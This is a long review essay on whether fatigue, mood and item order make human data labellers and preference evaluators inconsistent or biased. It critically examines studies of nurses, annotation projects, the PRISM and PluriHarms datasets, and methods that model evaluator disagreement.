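The best-known study of fatigue is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, which Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso published in 2011. They found that judges granted parole in about 65% of cases at the start of a session and in almost none by the end. The rate rose again after a food break. The usual interpretation was that tired judges fall back on the easy, safe decision to keep the prisoner in prison.

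That interpretation assumes the cases came up in a nearly random order. If prisoners with weaker cases tended to come up just before a break, the same pattern would appear even if the judges weren't tired. Critics argued mainly that the effect was probably overestimated. A later attempt to reproduce it found a weaker effect, and other studies of judges have had mixed results. The largest court study covered in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026) included 39,157 cases and found small and inconsistent effects.

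Researchers used to describe self-control as a resource that runs out with use, an idea called ego depletion, but several preregistered studies failed to reproduce its standard result. A more recent view is that tired people are less *willing* to make an effort, because effort feels more burdensome.

Choudhury and Saravanan review 23 studies, 13 of them in healthcare, and treat decision fatigue as real. Some of the samples are very large. Clinicians ordered fewer prostate cancer tests later in the day across 1.6 million appointments, and financial analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day, across more than 600,000 forecasts. But other things also change during the day, and a large sample doesn't correct for them. The analysts, for example, tended to issue forecasts for important firms first, so their later forecasts were about different companies.

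### Nurses at the end of a shift

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this problem in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They studied nurses on a Swedish telephone advice line who rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone in person, on a five-level scale from "wait" to "immediately". The study was a registered report, meaning that the journal accepted the plan before the researchers had access to the new data.

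Their predictions come from an economic theory called rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of finding out more against the effort it takes. Applied to a choice between answers A and B, the theory gives

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \log\frac{p_A}{p_B} + \frac{u_A-u_B}{\lambda}$$

Here $u_A$ and $u_B$ are how good the answers really are, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are how often the person picks each kind of answer overall, and $\lambda$ is how burdensome the person finds effort. If the person has no habitual preference, this is the Bradley–Terry model with the score gap divided by $\lambda$.

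Fatigue raises $\lambda$, which makes evaluators rely less on quality and more on habit. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 1, but B is shorter, and the evaluator picks the shorter answer 60% of the time when quality is equal. With $\lambda = 1$, they choose A about 64% of the time. If fatigue doubles $\lambda$ and the habit stays the same, that falls to 52%.

Andersson and colleagues predicted from this reasoning that tired nurses would more often give a complaint the rating they usually give that type. They also predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings on average, because sending a patient to be seen is safer than asking more questions to rule something out.

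In the early afternoon, nurses finishing a morning shift work alongside nurses who have just arrived, and calls from the same pool of patients reach both groups in nearly random order. On average, the morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and about four calls for the afternoon nurses. The researchers also compared calls just before and just after a break, using only breaks with at least five calls in quick succession on either side.

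Each result has a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Here, a Bayes factor of 22 means the data are 22 times more likely if fatigue has no effect than if it has the predicted effect. An odds ratio above 1 or a positive $d$ would fit the predictions.

| Comparison | Outcome | Estimated effect of fatigue (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no effect |
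|---|---|---|---|
| End of shift against start | Gives usual rating | Odds ratio 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 |
| End of shift against start | Urgency | $d$ = 0.05 (−0.002 to 0.102) | 22 |
| Before a break against after | Gives usual rating | Odds ratio 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 |
| Before a break against after | Urgency | $d$ = −0.04 (−0.103 to 0.020) | 48 |

The Bayes factors make the result look a little more decisive than it is. They depend on what effect sizes the researchers thought possible beforehand, and the analysis allowed for enormous ones. For urgency, the assumed effects had a standard deviation of 10 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When most of the assumed effects are that large, a tiny difference looks like strong evidence against an effect. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the end-of-shift estimate for urgency gives a Bayes factor of about 1.4 in favour of an effect, which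 is close to no evidence either way. The results around breaks still count against the predictions, because those estimates are in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

The intervals are more informative. They rule out effects close to those in the earlier literature, and even the $d$ of 0.2 that the researchers designed the study to detect, which was half the size of one earlier estimate. But they are compatible with a slight rise in urgency at the end of a shift.

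### How to find fatigue that isn't there

The same nurses' ratings show how earlier studies could have mistaken differences between cases for decision fatigue. The nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at around six in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. Decision fatigue could explain this rise, but people who phone at midnight may have more urgent problems than people who phone at eight, and most other clinics are closed by then. When Andersson and colleagues compared nurses who were taking calls at the same time, the pattern mostly disappeared.

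Researchers also have a lot of freedom in choosing how to measure fatigue and what to count as its effects. They can measure it by time of day, number of cases or time since a break. They can count either shorter or longer calls as an effect of fatigue, since tired nurses might ask fewer questions or think more slowly. In the Swedish data, calls were slightly longer before a break and slightly shorter at the end of a shift, with a $d$ of about 0.05 in each case. A researcher who had looked at only one of these results could have reported it as an effect of fatigue.

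If someone runs ten independent tests on data with no real effect, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 40% chance that at least one will come out positive. A researcher can make this mistake honestly, by trying a few reasonable analyses, finding one that gives a positive result, and believing it was the obvious one to run. Registering the analysis plan in advance prevents this, which is a good reason to give the Swedish study more weight than many of the older ones.

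Of the studies here, this one also has working conditions most like those of preference labelling. The nurses made skilled judgements one after another for hours, taking about 21 calls per shift. But they rated one case at a time with the help of decision-support software, and a careless answer could have harmed the caller. An evaluator choosing between two explanations of photosynthesis may find it easier to stop trying.

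### A night without sleep

One small experiment found an effect that might worry a developer. For *The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue*, Engle-Friedman, Mathew and colleagues (2018) kept 20 students awake all night and let 19 others sleep at home. In the morning, both groups judged an attractive refrigerator with a bad customer review and an ugly one with a good review.

The students who had stayed up rated the ugly refrigerator's quality 3.4 out of 5, against 4.2 from those who had slept. The tired students seem to have paid more attention to its looks and less to the review. The paper reports a $d$ of 1.58 for this difference, but its averages and standard deviations give about 1.0. Ratings of the attractive refrigerator did not differ reliably between the groups. Across both groups, however, students who felt more tired rated the attractive refrigerator higher and the ugly one lower.

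The sleepless students were also more likely to skip the instructions for another task: 90% did, compared with 58% of the other students. This could matter for preference labelling, where developers rely on evaluators to follow written guidelines. But how tired the students said they felt did not predict who skipped the instructions.

Choosing between a good-looking product and a well-reviewed one is fairly similar to choosing between a neatly formatted answer and a correct one. If tired evaluators behaved like these students, their labels would be systematically biased towards presentation over substance. But the evidence is thin. The study compared groups totalling 39 people on 15 outcomes, and five differed significantly. That is more than chance alone would usually produce, but with groups this small the effect sizes are probably exaggerated. Someone who has been awake for 22 to 30 hours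 is also much more tired than someone at the end of a shift.

### What the null results leave open

The large studies mostly compare averages, which is the right way to look for systematic bias but can miss random error. Suppose sadness makes half of people more cautious and the other half more reckless by the same amount. The average would stay the same, so an experiment on sadness would find no effect even though sadness had changed everyone's choice. If fatigue had made nurses' ratings more scattered, tired nurses should have given their usual ratings less often, and there was no clear sign of that. But no nurse rated the same call twice, so the study couldn't measure how consistent each nurse was.

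Small biases could also persist, because an effect of $d = 0.05$ would be almost impossible to notice in one evaluator's work, even if every evaluator shared it.

The experiments also tested only brief, mild influences on mood and fatigue. A film clip lasts a few minutes, and the Swedish nurses worked ordinary shifts with breaks. None of the studies followed people who read distressing messages for hours, day after day, as some evaluators do. Nobody has measured how much this affects their judgements, so we shouldn't assume the effect is large, but we also can't infer much about it from studies that used film clips.

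All of the mood and emotion experiments tested incidental affect, meaning feelings unrelated to what was being judged. Their null results are no reason to think that evaluators ignore feelings caused by the answers themselves.

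## Do the people who label data judge differently as they tire, or from one day to the next?

Labelling software often stores the time of every judgement, and some projects show people the same items twice. Researchers can use this data to check whether evaluators' work changes as a project goes on and how often evaluators contradict themselves. Most of the items are tweets, photographs or short texts rather than pairs of chatbot answers, but the job is similar because evaluators make one small judgement after another for hours or weeks.

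### Three students and seven batches of tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana. The students marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. They practised on 65 tweets, then labelled seven batches of 500 between March and May.

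The researchers measured agreement between the students with a kappa statistic, which is 0 if people agree no more often than if they picked at random and 1 if they always agree. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, that means two students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets at the start and about 68% at the end. The students also sped up, from a median of about 20 seconds per tweet during practice to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. They, and two students in particular, increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9.

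All this looks like fatigue, and Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign of "autopilot", but some details fit that explanation less well. Students spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about. Their speed rose most between the first two batches, when agreement held steady, and agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth, after speed had levelled off.

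Longer runs can also come from the tweets themselves. In the finished dataset, 15% of tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If those labels came up in random order, the average run would be

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.15^2 - 0.42^2 - 0.43^2} \approx 1.6$$

In a batch with 60% negative, 30% neutral and 10% positive tweets, the average run of identical labels would be about 1.9 tweets long, even if the students read every tweet with care. The team released the timestamps, so anyone can test this by shuffling the labels within each batch and checking whether the runs get shorter.

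The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first student from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and draw the line between labels in similar places. But the students also worked closest together in the early batches, so the effect of the time gap is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that changed between March and May.

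The three labelers may also have talked to each other. They spent 9 to 20 seconds on each tweet and stayed within a minute of each other for 901 tweets, so they were moving through the list almost in step. They could not see each other's labels, but if they were sitting in the same room, a few remarks could have produced near-perfect agreement.

The fifth batch coincided with assignment deadlines and tests, and the students spread the seventh over a month that ran into the end of the semester. They may well have been tired, bored or busy by then, but nobody asked them whether they were.

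Agreement between people is also a poor way to detect some kinds of fatigue. More random slips by each student would have lowered agreement, but if all three had got into the habit of clicking "neutral" when in doubt, agreement would have risen even as the labels got worse.

### Practice pulls the other way

In *Crowdsourcing image analysis for plant phenomics to generate ground truth data* (Zhou, Siegel and colleagues, 2018), 126 people drew boxes around the tassels in 80 photographs of maize. Some were paid online workers and others were students earning course credit. Each person saw the photographs in a different random order, so the hard ones would not consistently come last.

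People spent about 1% less time on each photograph than on the one before, so the last took less than half as long as the first. Over the whole task, accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by only about 0.006 in one group of paid workers and 0.02 in the other. The researchers call the effect of fatigue minor in all the groups, but the students' accuracy fell by 0.00095 per photograph, or about 0.075 by the end. For comparison, the students were about 0.1 less accurate than the paid workers overall.

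Even so, software trained on the students' boxes recognised tassels about as well as software trained on the paid workers' boxes, so worse labels don't always make a worse model. The study left out 35 people who started but did not finish, and they may have been the most tired or bored. The task took only about half an hour, so we can't infer much from it about the ninth hour of a shift.

In *Maximizing human effort for analyzing scientific images* (Brenskelle, Guralnick and colleagues, 2020), the online volunteers who did the most work were the most accurate. The volunteers looked for flowers, fruits and leaves in images of dried plants. Those who labelled a single image got 82% of their answers right, while those who labelled more than 100 got 96% right. The difference could come from practice, or people who were good at the task may have enjoyed it and stayed. To tell which, we would need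 to compare how accurate each group was on its first few images.

A stronger design gives the same people the same items before and after a stretch of work. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, asked 25 evaluators to look for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues. Each evaluator labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch.

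By the end, the evaluators reported a heavier workload, with more effort and frustration. They were also more confident and faster, taking 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6. Language models that learned from the second set of labels did slightly better than those that learned from the first. Given 30 labelled examples, DeepSeek-V3.2 had an overlap of 0.536 with the evaluators' labels on other dialogues when the examples came from the second set, compared with 0.521 when they came from the first.

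So people can feel worse about the work while producing labels that are no less useful. But the improvement is small, and the researchers tested the models on labels the same evaluators gave during the two weeks between the two rounds. The second set may match those labels better just because the evaluators had settled into habits by then, good or bad. The evaluators also attended a question-and-answer session after the first round, which might have helped.

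Fatigue, boredom, practice and a change in the items can look much the same in a log of labels. Presenting items in random order, as Zhou and colleagues did, prevents a systematic change in the items. A night's rest should undo fatigue but not practice. Switching to a different kind of item without a rest should relieve boredom more than fatigue. None of these four studies tested a rest or a switch, so they can show that evaluators' work changed but not that tiredness was the cause.

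### What came just before

Evaluators can also judge an item differently because of the items they saw before it. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) asked people to rate how subjective texts were, from 0 to 100. One evaluator said afterwards that, after several very subjective texts in a row, they might have looked for signs of objectivity in the next one and rated it lower than they otherwise would have. The paper cites experiments that found that order affected ratings of emotional intensity, product reviews, and hate speech and offensive language.

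If earlier items make an evaluator harsher on both answers, the effect may cancel out in a comparison, as the effect of a mood can. But contrast with earlier items can affect the judgment of one answer more than the other. After ten long-winded replies, an evaluator might find the next long reply tiresome and the short one beside it a relief. The evaluator who had been reading sad messages since lunch could have picked the short condolence reply because of this contrast, even without being tired.

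The developer has some control over whether these effects become random error or systematic bias. They are mostly random error if each evaluator sees the items in a different random order, as in the Estonian project, but they become a systematic bias if everyone sees the same order.

### How often people agree with themselves

Intra-annotator agreement is how often one evaluator gives the same judgement when shown the same item again. In subjective tasks, people often contradict their own earlier labels.

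| Study | What people judged | Time between sittings | Agreement with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markiewicz and colleagues | Which of 20 influence techniques a dialogue contains | Two to four weeks | 0.44 on average (alpha) |
| Gailit and colleagues | How subjective a text is, from 0 to 100 | Four months | 0.58 and 0.42 for two people (correlation) |
| Shvets | Which of seven roles a passage plays in a myth | Five weeks to ten months | 0.17 to 0.29 for one person (kappa) |

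All three measures equal 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement, but they are not on the same scale, so the table doesn't show that one task is twice as hard as another.

The 25 evaluators in Markiewicz and colleagues' study agreed with their own earlier labels more than with each other's, and alpha between evaluators was only 0.32. Psychologists and communication experts were more self-consistent than the teenagers, parents and teachers (0.51 against 0.39). Consistency also varied by technique, and when evaluators saw a dialogue again, they kept about 75% of their "flattery" labels but only 41% of their "liking" labels. Some of these changes may have been corrections by evaluators who had learned something since their first answer.

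The Estonian figures probably understate how consistent people are. Of the 250 texts that two evaluators rated again, the researchers had picked 220 because one person's first score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two. Choosing texts this way will catch many slips, which people don't usually repeat. It also helps explain why the two evaluators agreed more with each other the second time (0.68) than either did with their own earlier scores.

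A low agreement score can also hide a pattern in how the labels changed. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments on three occasions and labelled each segment's role in the story, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert cut the texts in much the same places each time but changed many of the labels, despite having devised them. In two of the myths, the expert often assigned the same sequence of roles but started a role one step earlier or later. Kappa counts each shift as a plain disagreement. The study covers one person reading very unusual texts, so the size of the scores may not carry over to other people.

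It is not obvious how much self-contradiction should worry a developer, because the Bradley–Terry model expects plenty of it. If an evaluator picks answer A with probability $p$ each time, independently, the chance of making the same choice twice is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

When two answers' scores differ by 1, the probability $p$ of choosing the higher-scored answer is 0.73, and an evaluator who judges the pair twice makes the same choice only 61% of the time. When the scores differ by 3, the two choices match 91% of the time. These figures assume that all the randomness lies within each person and none in differences between people. An evaluator who reverses 39% of their choices between close answers could therefore be behaving exactly as the formula assumes. The formula becomes inaccurate when reversals also depend on factors such as the hour or the previous item.

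### Labels without a preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues go further and conclude from inconsistency that some labels record no preference at all. They borrow the idea from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart. He called these answers non-attitudes, given by people who had no opinion but answered because they were asked.

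A constructed preference, which a person puts together on the spot, rests on the considerations that come to mind at the time, and these might be different next week. Psychologists have shown that people may choose option A over option B and then rate B higher, because choosing and rating draw attention to different things. If mood affects which considerations come to mind, it should influence constructed preferences more than settled ones, though this is an inference.

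To see which kinds occur in AI feedback, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where one person scored identical replies from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart, out of 100. They found 44 cases and sorted them into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | An accurate answer about whether you can bury a geocache scored 89 and 15 | Leave the label out or give it less weight |
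| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Ask the question better and interpret the label with caution |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the evaluators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political opinion scored 63 and 85 | Use the label for training |

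The non-attitudes include the greeting that one evaluator scored 10, 50 and 100. Three scores make three pairs, so that evaluator may account for three of the 44 cases.

The categories describe people's states of mind, but the researchers assigned them mainly by looking at the content. If they could think of no reason to have a preference about an exchange, such as a greeting, they called the inconsistency a non-attitude. This method nearly guarantees their finding that all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were non-attitudes. The classification of the geocache answer is particularly doubtful. Most people prefer accurate answers to inaccurate ones, so a score of 15 could just as well come from a misclick, a hasty reading or a flash of temper.

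Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe what evaluators were thinking and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently. They also looked only at cases where the scores differed, so the 44 cases don't show how often people gave the same reply the same score.

### What counts as inconsistent

The paper's headline rates cover a broader set of cases. In PRISM, the researchers found 683 pairs in which one person had scored replies to very similar prompts, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 (20%). But only 65 of those 136 pairs involved the same reply. In the other 71, the person had scored two different replies differently, which is what PRISM asked people to do. An appendix reports a rate of 55% for a pool of 43,933 pairs, but that pool probably also contains many pairs of different replies.

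PluriHarms, the second dataset, contains people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are, from 0 to 100. The researchers picked seven pairs of similar prompts, which gave them 673 pairs of ratings from 100 people. In 240 of these (36%), the ratings differed by at least 15 points. But in four of the seven pairs, the researchers themselves considered one prompt more harmful than the other. Going by the definitions in their appendix, 106 of the 240 differences came from evaluators who agreed with the researchers and rated that prompt more than 15 points higher.

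A stricter count in the same paper is more convincing. It includes only cases where an evaluator's ratings differed by more than 30 points on prompts that meant the same thing, or where an evaluator rated the milder prompt as worse by more than 15 points. That leaves 78 of the 673, or 12%. In the most extreme case, an evaluator gave 100 to one request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. But evaluators on average also rated the first request higher, at 80 compared with 65, so the most likely explanation is the wording, which would have the same effect on any day.

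The 15-point threshold also needs care, because Ghafouri and colleagues chose it as roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's own scores. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 32% of values lie more than one standard deviation from the mean, however wide the distribution is. When the researchers used each evaluator's own standard deviation instead of 15 points, 31% of the PluriHarms pairs exceeded it, a figure that a very steady group of people could also have produced. In PRISM, 46% did. The average difference, 16 points in PluriHarms and 24 in PRISM, is a better measure of how steady people are, though the same caution about which pairs were included applies.

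### Do inconsistent evaluators change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistent evaluators are more lenient about harm. If that is right, their inconsistency comes with a systematic bias.

They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and gave each evaluator an inconsistency ratio for every theme in which that person had rated at least five prompts:

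$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the person's ratings}}$$

A ratio well below 1 means that an evaluator rates prompts on the same theme more alike than an equal number of random prompts. The more consistent half of the evaluators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. The researchers then simulated panels of five evaluators, counting a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. When they kept only the more consistent half of the evaluators, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts.

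The problem is that this ratio measures how differently a person rates different prompts on one theme, and doesn't involve repeated judgements of the same prompt. Some prompts about privacy are more harmful than others, and an evaluator who notices this will get a higher ratio than one who rates them all 90.

Evaluators who rate near the top of the scale could also look consistent just because the scale ends at 100. Suppose two evaluators would each repeat every score exactly if asked again. The lenient one scores ten prompts 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, and the five worst prompts, scored 50 to 90, share a theme. The strict one would score every prompt 40 points higher but has to stop at 100, so those five get 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100. The ratio of the variance within that theme to the variance across all ten prompts is 250/917, or 0.27, for the lenient evaluator and 20/521, or 0.04, for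 the strict one. The strict evaluator therefore appears seven times as consistent, although both are equally stable.

The researchers divide by each person's own variance to allow for differences in how people use the scale, which helps. If the five milder prompts also formed a theme, the strict evaluator would have a higher ratio for that theme (0.48 against 0.27), and the two people's averages would be almost equal. The ceiling matters most when mild prompts don't belong to any harm theme and so count only in the denominator. The ceiling could therefore explain some of the link between strictness and consistency, but estimating how much would require the ratings themselves. A cleaner test would ask people to rate the same prompts twice and leave out scores near either end of the scale.

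The paper's summary says that filtering out inconsistent evaluators moves average ratings by over 13 points, but that figure is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the evaluators. If the halves gave equal numbers of ratings, dropping one would move the overall average by about half as much, which is still enough to push prompts rated near 50 across the threshold for harmful. An appendix counts 17 changed verdicts when the simulation keeps only the more consistent evaluators and 11 when it keeps only the less consistent ones. So the choice of evaluators clearly affects which prompts a small panel calls harmful, but the evidence that *unstable* evaluators cause a bias is weak.

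### Who measured a feeling?

An evaluator who scores the same reply 89 one day and 15 another is inconsistent, but that isn't evidence of a mood unless someone measured the evaluator's mood. None of the studies by Ghafouri, Abdulmumin, Gailit, Shvets, Zhou, Brenskelle and their respective colleagues did so, and their results are compatible with mood having a large effect on ratings or none at all.

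Markiewicz and colleagues asked evaluators about their frustration and workload, but only twice, after the first and last rounds, so the answers can't show whether someone labelled differently when more frustrated. In interviews, evaluators said that dialogues they found unrealistic had provoked negative emotions. Those emotions were reactions to the material, and knowing about them might help a developer who wants realistic dialogues.

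Rother, Niemann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the difficulty of annotating medical data in crowdworking*, attached sensors to the hands of 29 students to record the electrical activity of their skin, which rises with stress. Each student judged whether 30 health records looked more like those of people with or without a fatty liver. The researchers found no overall correlation between stress and correct answers. Correlations appeared when they took into account which record a student was judging, and they concluded that stress and correctness both depend on the record. The sensors don't distinguish pleasant from unpleasant feelings, so the study tested stress but not good or bad moods.

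A project that already repeats some items could also record evaluators' mood at little extra cost. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each evaluator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and estimate that repeating 5% would add \$250 to a \$5,000 project. If evaluators also reported their mood at the start of each sitting, a developer could compare repeats within a sitting with repeats on different days.

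Suppose evaluators reverse 30% of their choices when they repeat comparisons in the same sitting and 38% when they repeat them on another day. The extra 8 percentage points would include the effects of mood, sleep, practice and forgetting their first choice. To attribute any of the increase to mood, the developer would have to show that reversals follow reported moods, for instance that the same people favor long answers on their good days but not on their bad ones.

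## Does the case for treating disagreement as signal extend to passing moods?

When evaluators give the same item different labels, developers usually keep the majority's label and discard the rest as mistakes. This practice assumes that each item has one correct label, which Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) call a fallacy in their review of research on data labelling from 2020 to 2025. Many researchers now think that disagreement on subjective tasks carries information about the item or about the people judging it. Differences between the labels one person gives on good and bad days may be informative too.

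### Where the argument came from

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked groups of online workers to read medical sentences and choose how two terms in each were related. One sentence said that antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus, and everyone chose "treats". Another said that during the Second World War, when antibiotics were in short supply, people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. Workers split between "treats" and "prevents", because the sentence only hints at what antibiotics do. The split shows that the sentence is unclear, which a majority label would hide.

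Aroyo and Welty also used disagreement to find careless workers. They set aside the least clear sentences, then compared each worker's choices with everyone else's. They counted a worker's output as low quality if the worker consistently disagreed with the crowd and didn't generally agree with any other worker. An evaluator in a rare mood could fail this test despite reading carefully, because nobody else would be judging the same way.

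Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, separates errors, such as lapses of attention, from plausible differences in judgement. For example, if someone answers "Everything ok?" with "I'm just mad at my agent", evaluators can reasonably disagree about whether that means yes. Plank says telling errors from signal is still an important challenge, and asks researchers to publish details such as how long each label took.

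*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly counts disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and as signal when people have to draw on their own beliefs and experiences. Moods don't fit neatly into either category. An irritable evaluator who reads both replies and picks the shorter one hasn't made a careless mistake, but the choice may not reflect a lasting belief either.

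Some methods from this literature treat passing moods as noise by definition. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes one called disagreement deconvolution, which tests a classifier against each evaluator's stable opinion instead of the majority's. It preserves differences between people but treats a person's departures from their usual opinion as noise.

### What people disagree about

There is good evidence that some disagreements reflect lasting differences between people. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites studies in which feminist and anti-racist activists labelled hate speech differently from crowd workers, and in which evaluators' politics affected whether they saw a political statement as neutral. But *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) notes that demographic groups explain a lot of the variation in some datasets and little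 in others.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the argument to preference data. They used two datasets in which several evaluators judged each pair of answers, and found substantial disagreement about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They then read samples of these pairs and sorted them by the apparent cause of disagreement. The most common was length, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. In one case, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and evaluators disagreed about whether a 356-word answer was better than a 53-word one.

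Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than evaluators' errors, but their method can't really establish this. Their only category for errors covers mistakes in the answers, such as made-up facts, which evaluators may miss or weigh differently. They have no category for evaluators' own mistakes, such as misclicking or not reading to the end. Since two answers nearly always differ in length or format, a researcher looking for a sensible reason for a disagreement will usually find one.

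Even if the evaluator in the necklace case chose the 53-word answer because it was shorter, they may always like short answers, or may just have been tired that afternoon.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let evaluators accept more than one answer. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Twenty Malaysians took part, and three of them judged the answers to each prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two of the three answers were acceptable to a majority. Chua and colleagues argue that picking a single winner therefore hides valid alternatives.

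The participants' written reasons support this in particular cases, but the 79% figure adds little. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, each answer would have had about a 72% chance of winning a majority, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more such answers. The observed figure is almost exactly what random acceptance would produce, so it doesn't show whether the judgements reflect different viewpoints.

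### Predicting the spread of opinion, or each person's opinion

Researchers who want to keep disagreement can train a model to predict either how opinions are spread or what each person will say. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe a competition that tested both. In one item, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four evaluators rated the reply's sarcasm as 1, 3, 1 and 2 out of 6. A model that predicts the spread should put 50% on a rating of 1 and 25% each on 2 and 3, while a model that predicts each person's rating should also identify which evaluator gave the 3.

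For preference data, Zhang and colleagues built a reward model that predicts the spread. It gives each answer an average score $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, so the gap between two answers follows a bell curve:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

The correlation $\rho$ allows for evaluators who score similar answers alike. A gap between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, a gap from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a strong preference for A. The same cut-offs apply to negative gaps, which favor B. Training adjusts the averages and variances until the predicted shares match the evaluators' labels.

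Suppose A's average is 0.5 higher than B's. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 across evaluators, about 2% will strongly prefer A and almost nobody will strongly prefer B. If the standard deviation is 2, 31% will strongly prefer A and 16% will strongly prefer B. A Bradley–Terry model represents the difference between A and B as a single gap, so it can't distinguish mild agreement from division.

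Zhang and colleagues tested whether their model could tell strongly disputed pairs from pairs that evaluators agreed on. Given one of each from MultiPref, it ranked the disputed pair as more divisive 62% of the time, compared with 46% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels and 50% for guessing. On HelpSteer2, the new model scored 58% and Bradley–Terry scored 48%. The new model therefore captured some information about disagreement, though it still misjudged many pairs, and it predicted which answer people preferred about as well as Bradley–Terry did.

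This kind of model doesn't need data on who the evaluators were or how they felt. If moods make people's choices vary, the variance will include that variation. But the model can't distinguish a reply that divides people from one that each person likes on some days and dislikes on others. It also learns the mix of moods that evaluators had at work, which may differ from the mix among users.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues predicted each evaluator's labels instead. Their model turns a text into 768 numbers using layers that all evaluators share. Each evaluator has a separate output layer, which converts those numbers into a prediction of that person's label. Most evaluators never see most texts, so training compares predictions only with the labels each text received. Every label helps train the shared layers, while each output layer learns one person's labeling habits. To get a single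 answer, the researchers take a majority vote of the predictions.

In tests on detecting hate speech and six emotions, the method matched or beat training on majority labels in all seven tasks. Disagreement among its predictions also tracked disagreement among annotators better than standard measures of uncertainty did.

Later work needs less data per person. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, gave a language model ten of an evaluator's past labels and found that it could predict that person's new labels effectively. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) grouped evaluators who tended to agree and modelled each group, which worked better than majority labels or a separate model for each person.

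All these methods for modelling people rely on each person's habits recurring. An output layer for evaluator 7 is useful because evaluator 7's new labels resemble the old ones, and the dataset records which labels are theirs. Moods recur too, but a model can only connect one irritable afternoon with the next if the data marks both. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues list mood among the things that affect how people perceive emotion, but their model gives each person one output for all moods.

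Adding moods would also leave less data for each output. The hate speech dataset has 18 evaluators, with about 4,800 labels each. Splitting each person's labels evenly among three moods would require 54 outputs, with about 1,600 labels each.

### Separating real dissent from carelessness

A model that learns from every label also learns from careless ones. NUTMEG, a method from Ivey and colleagues, tries to discard these while keeping disagreements between groups. It extends an earlier method, MACE, which estimates how reliable each evaluator is but assumes that every item has one true label. In NUTMEG, the true label can differ between groups of evaluators.

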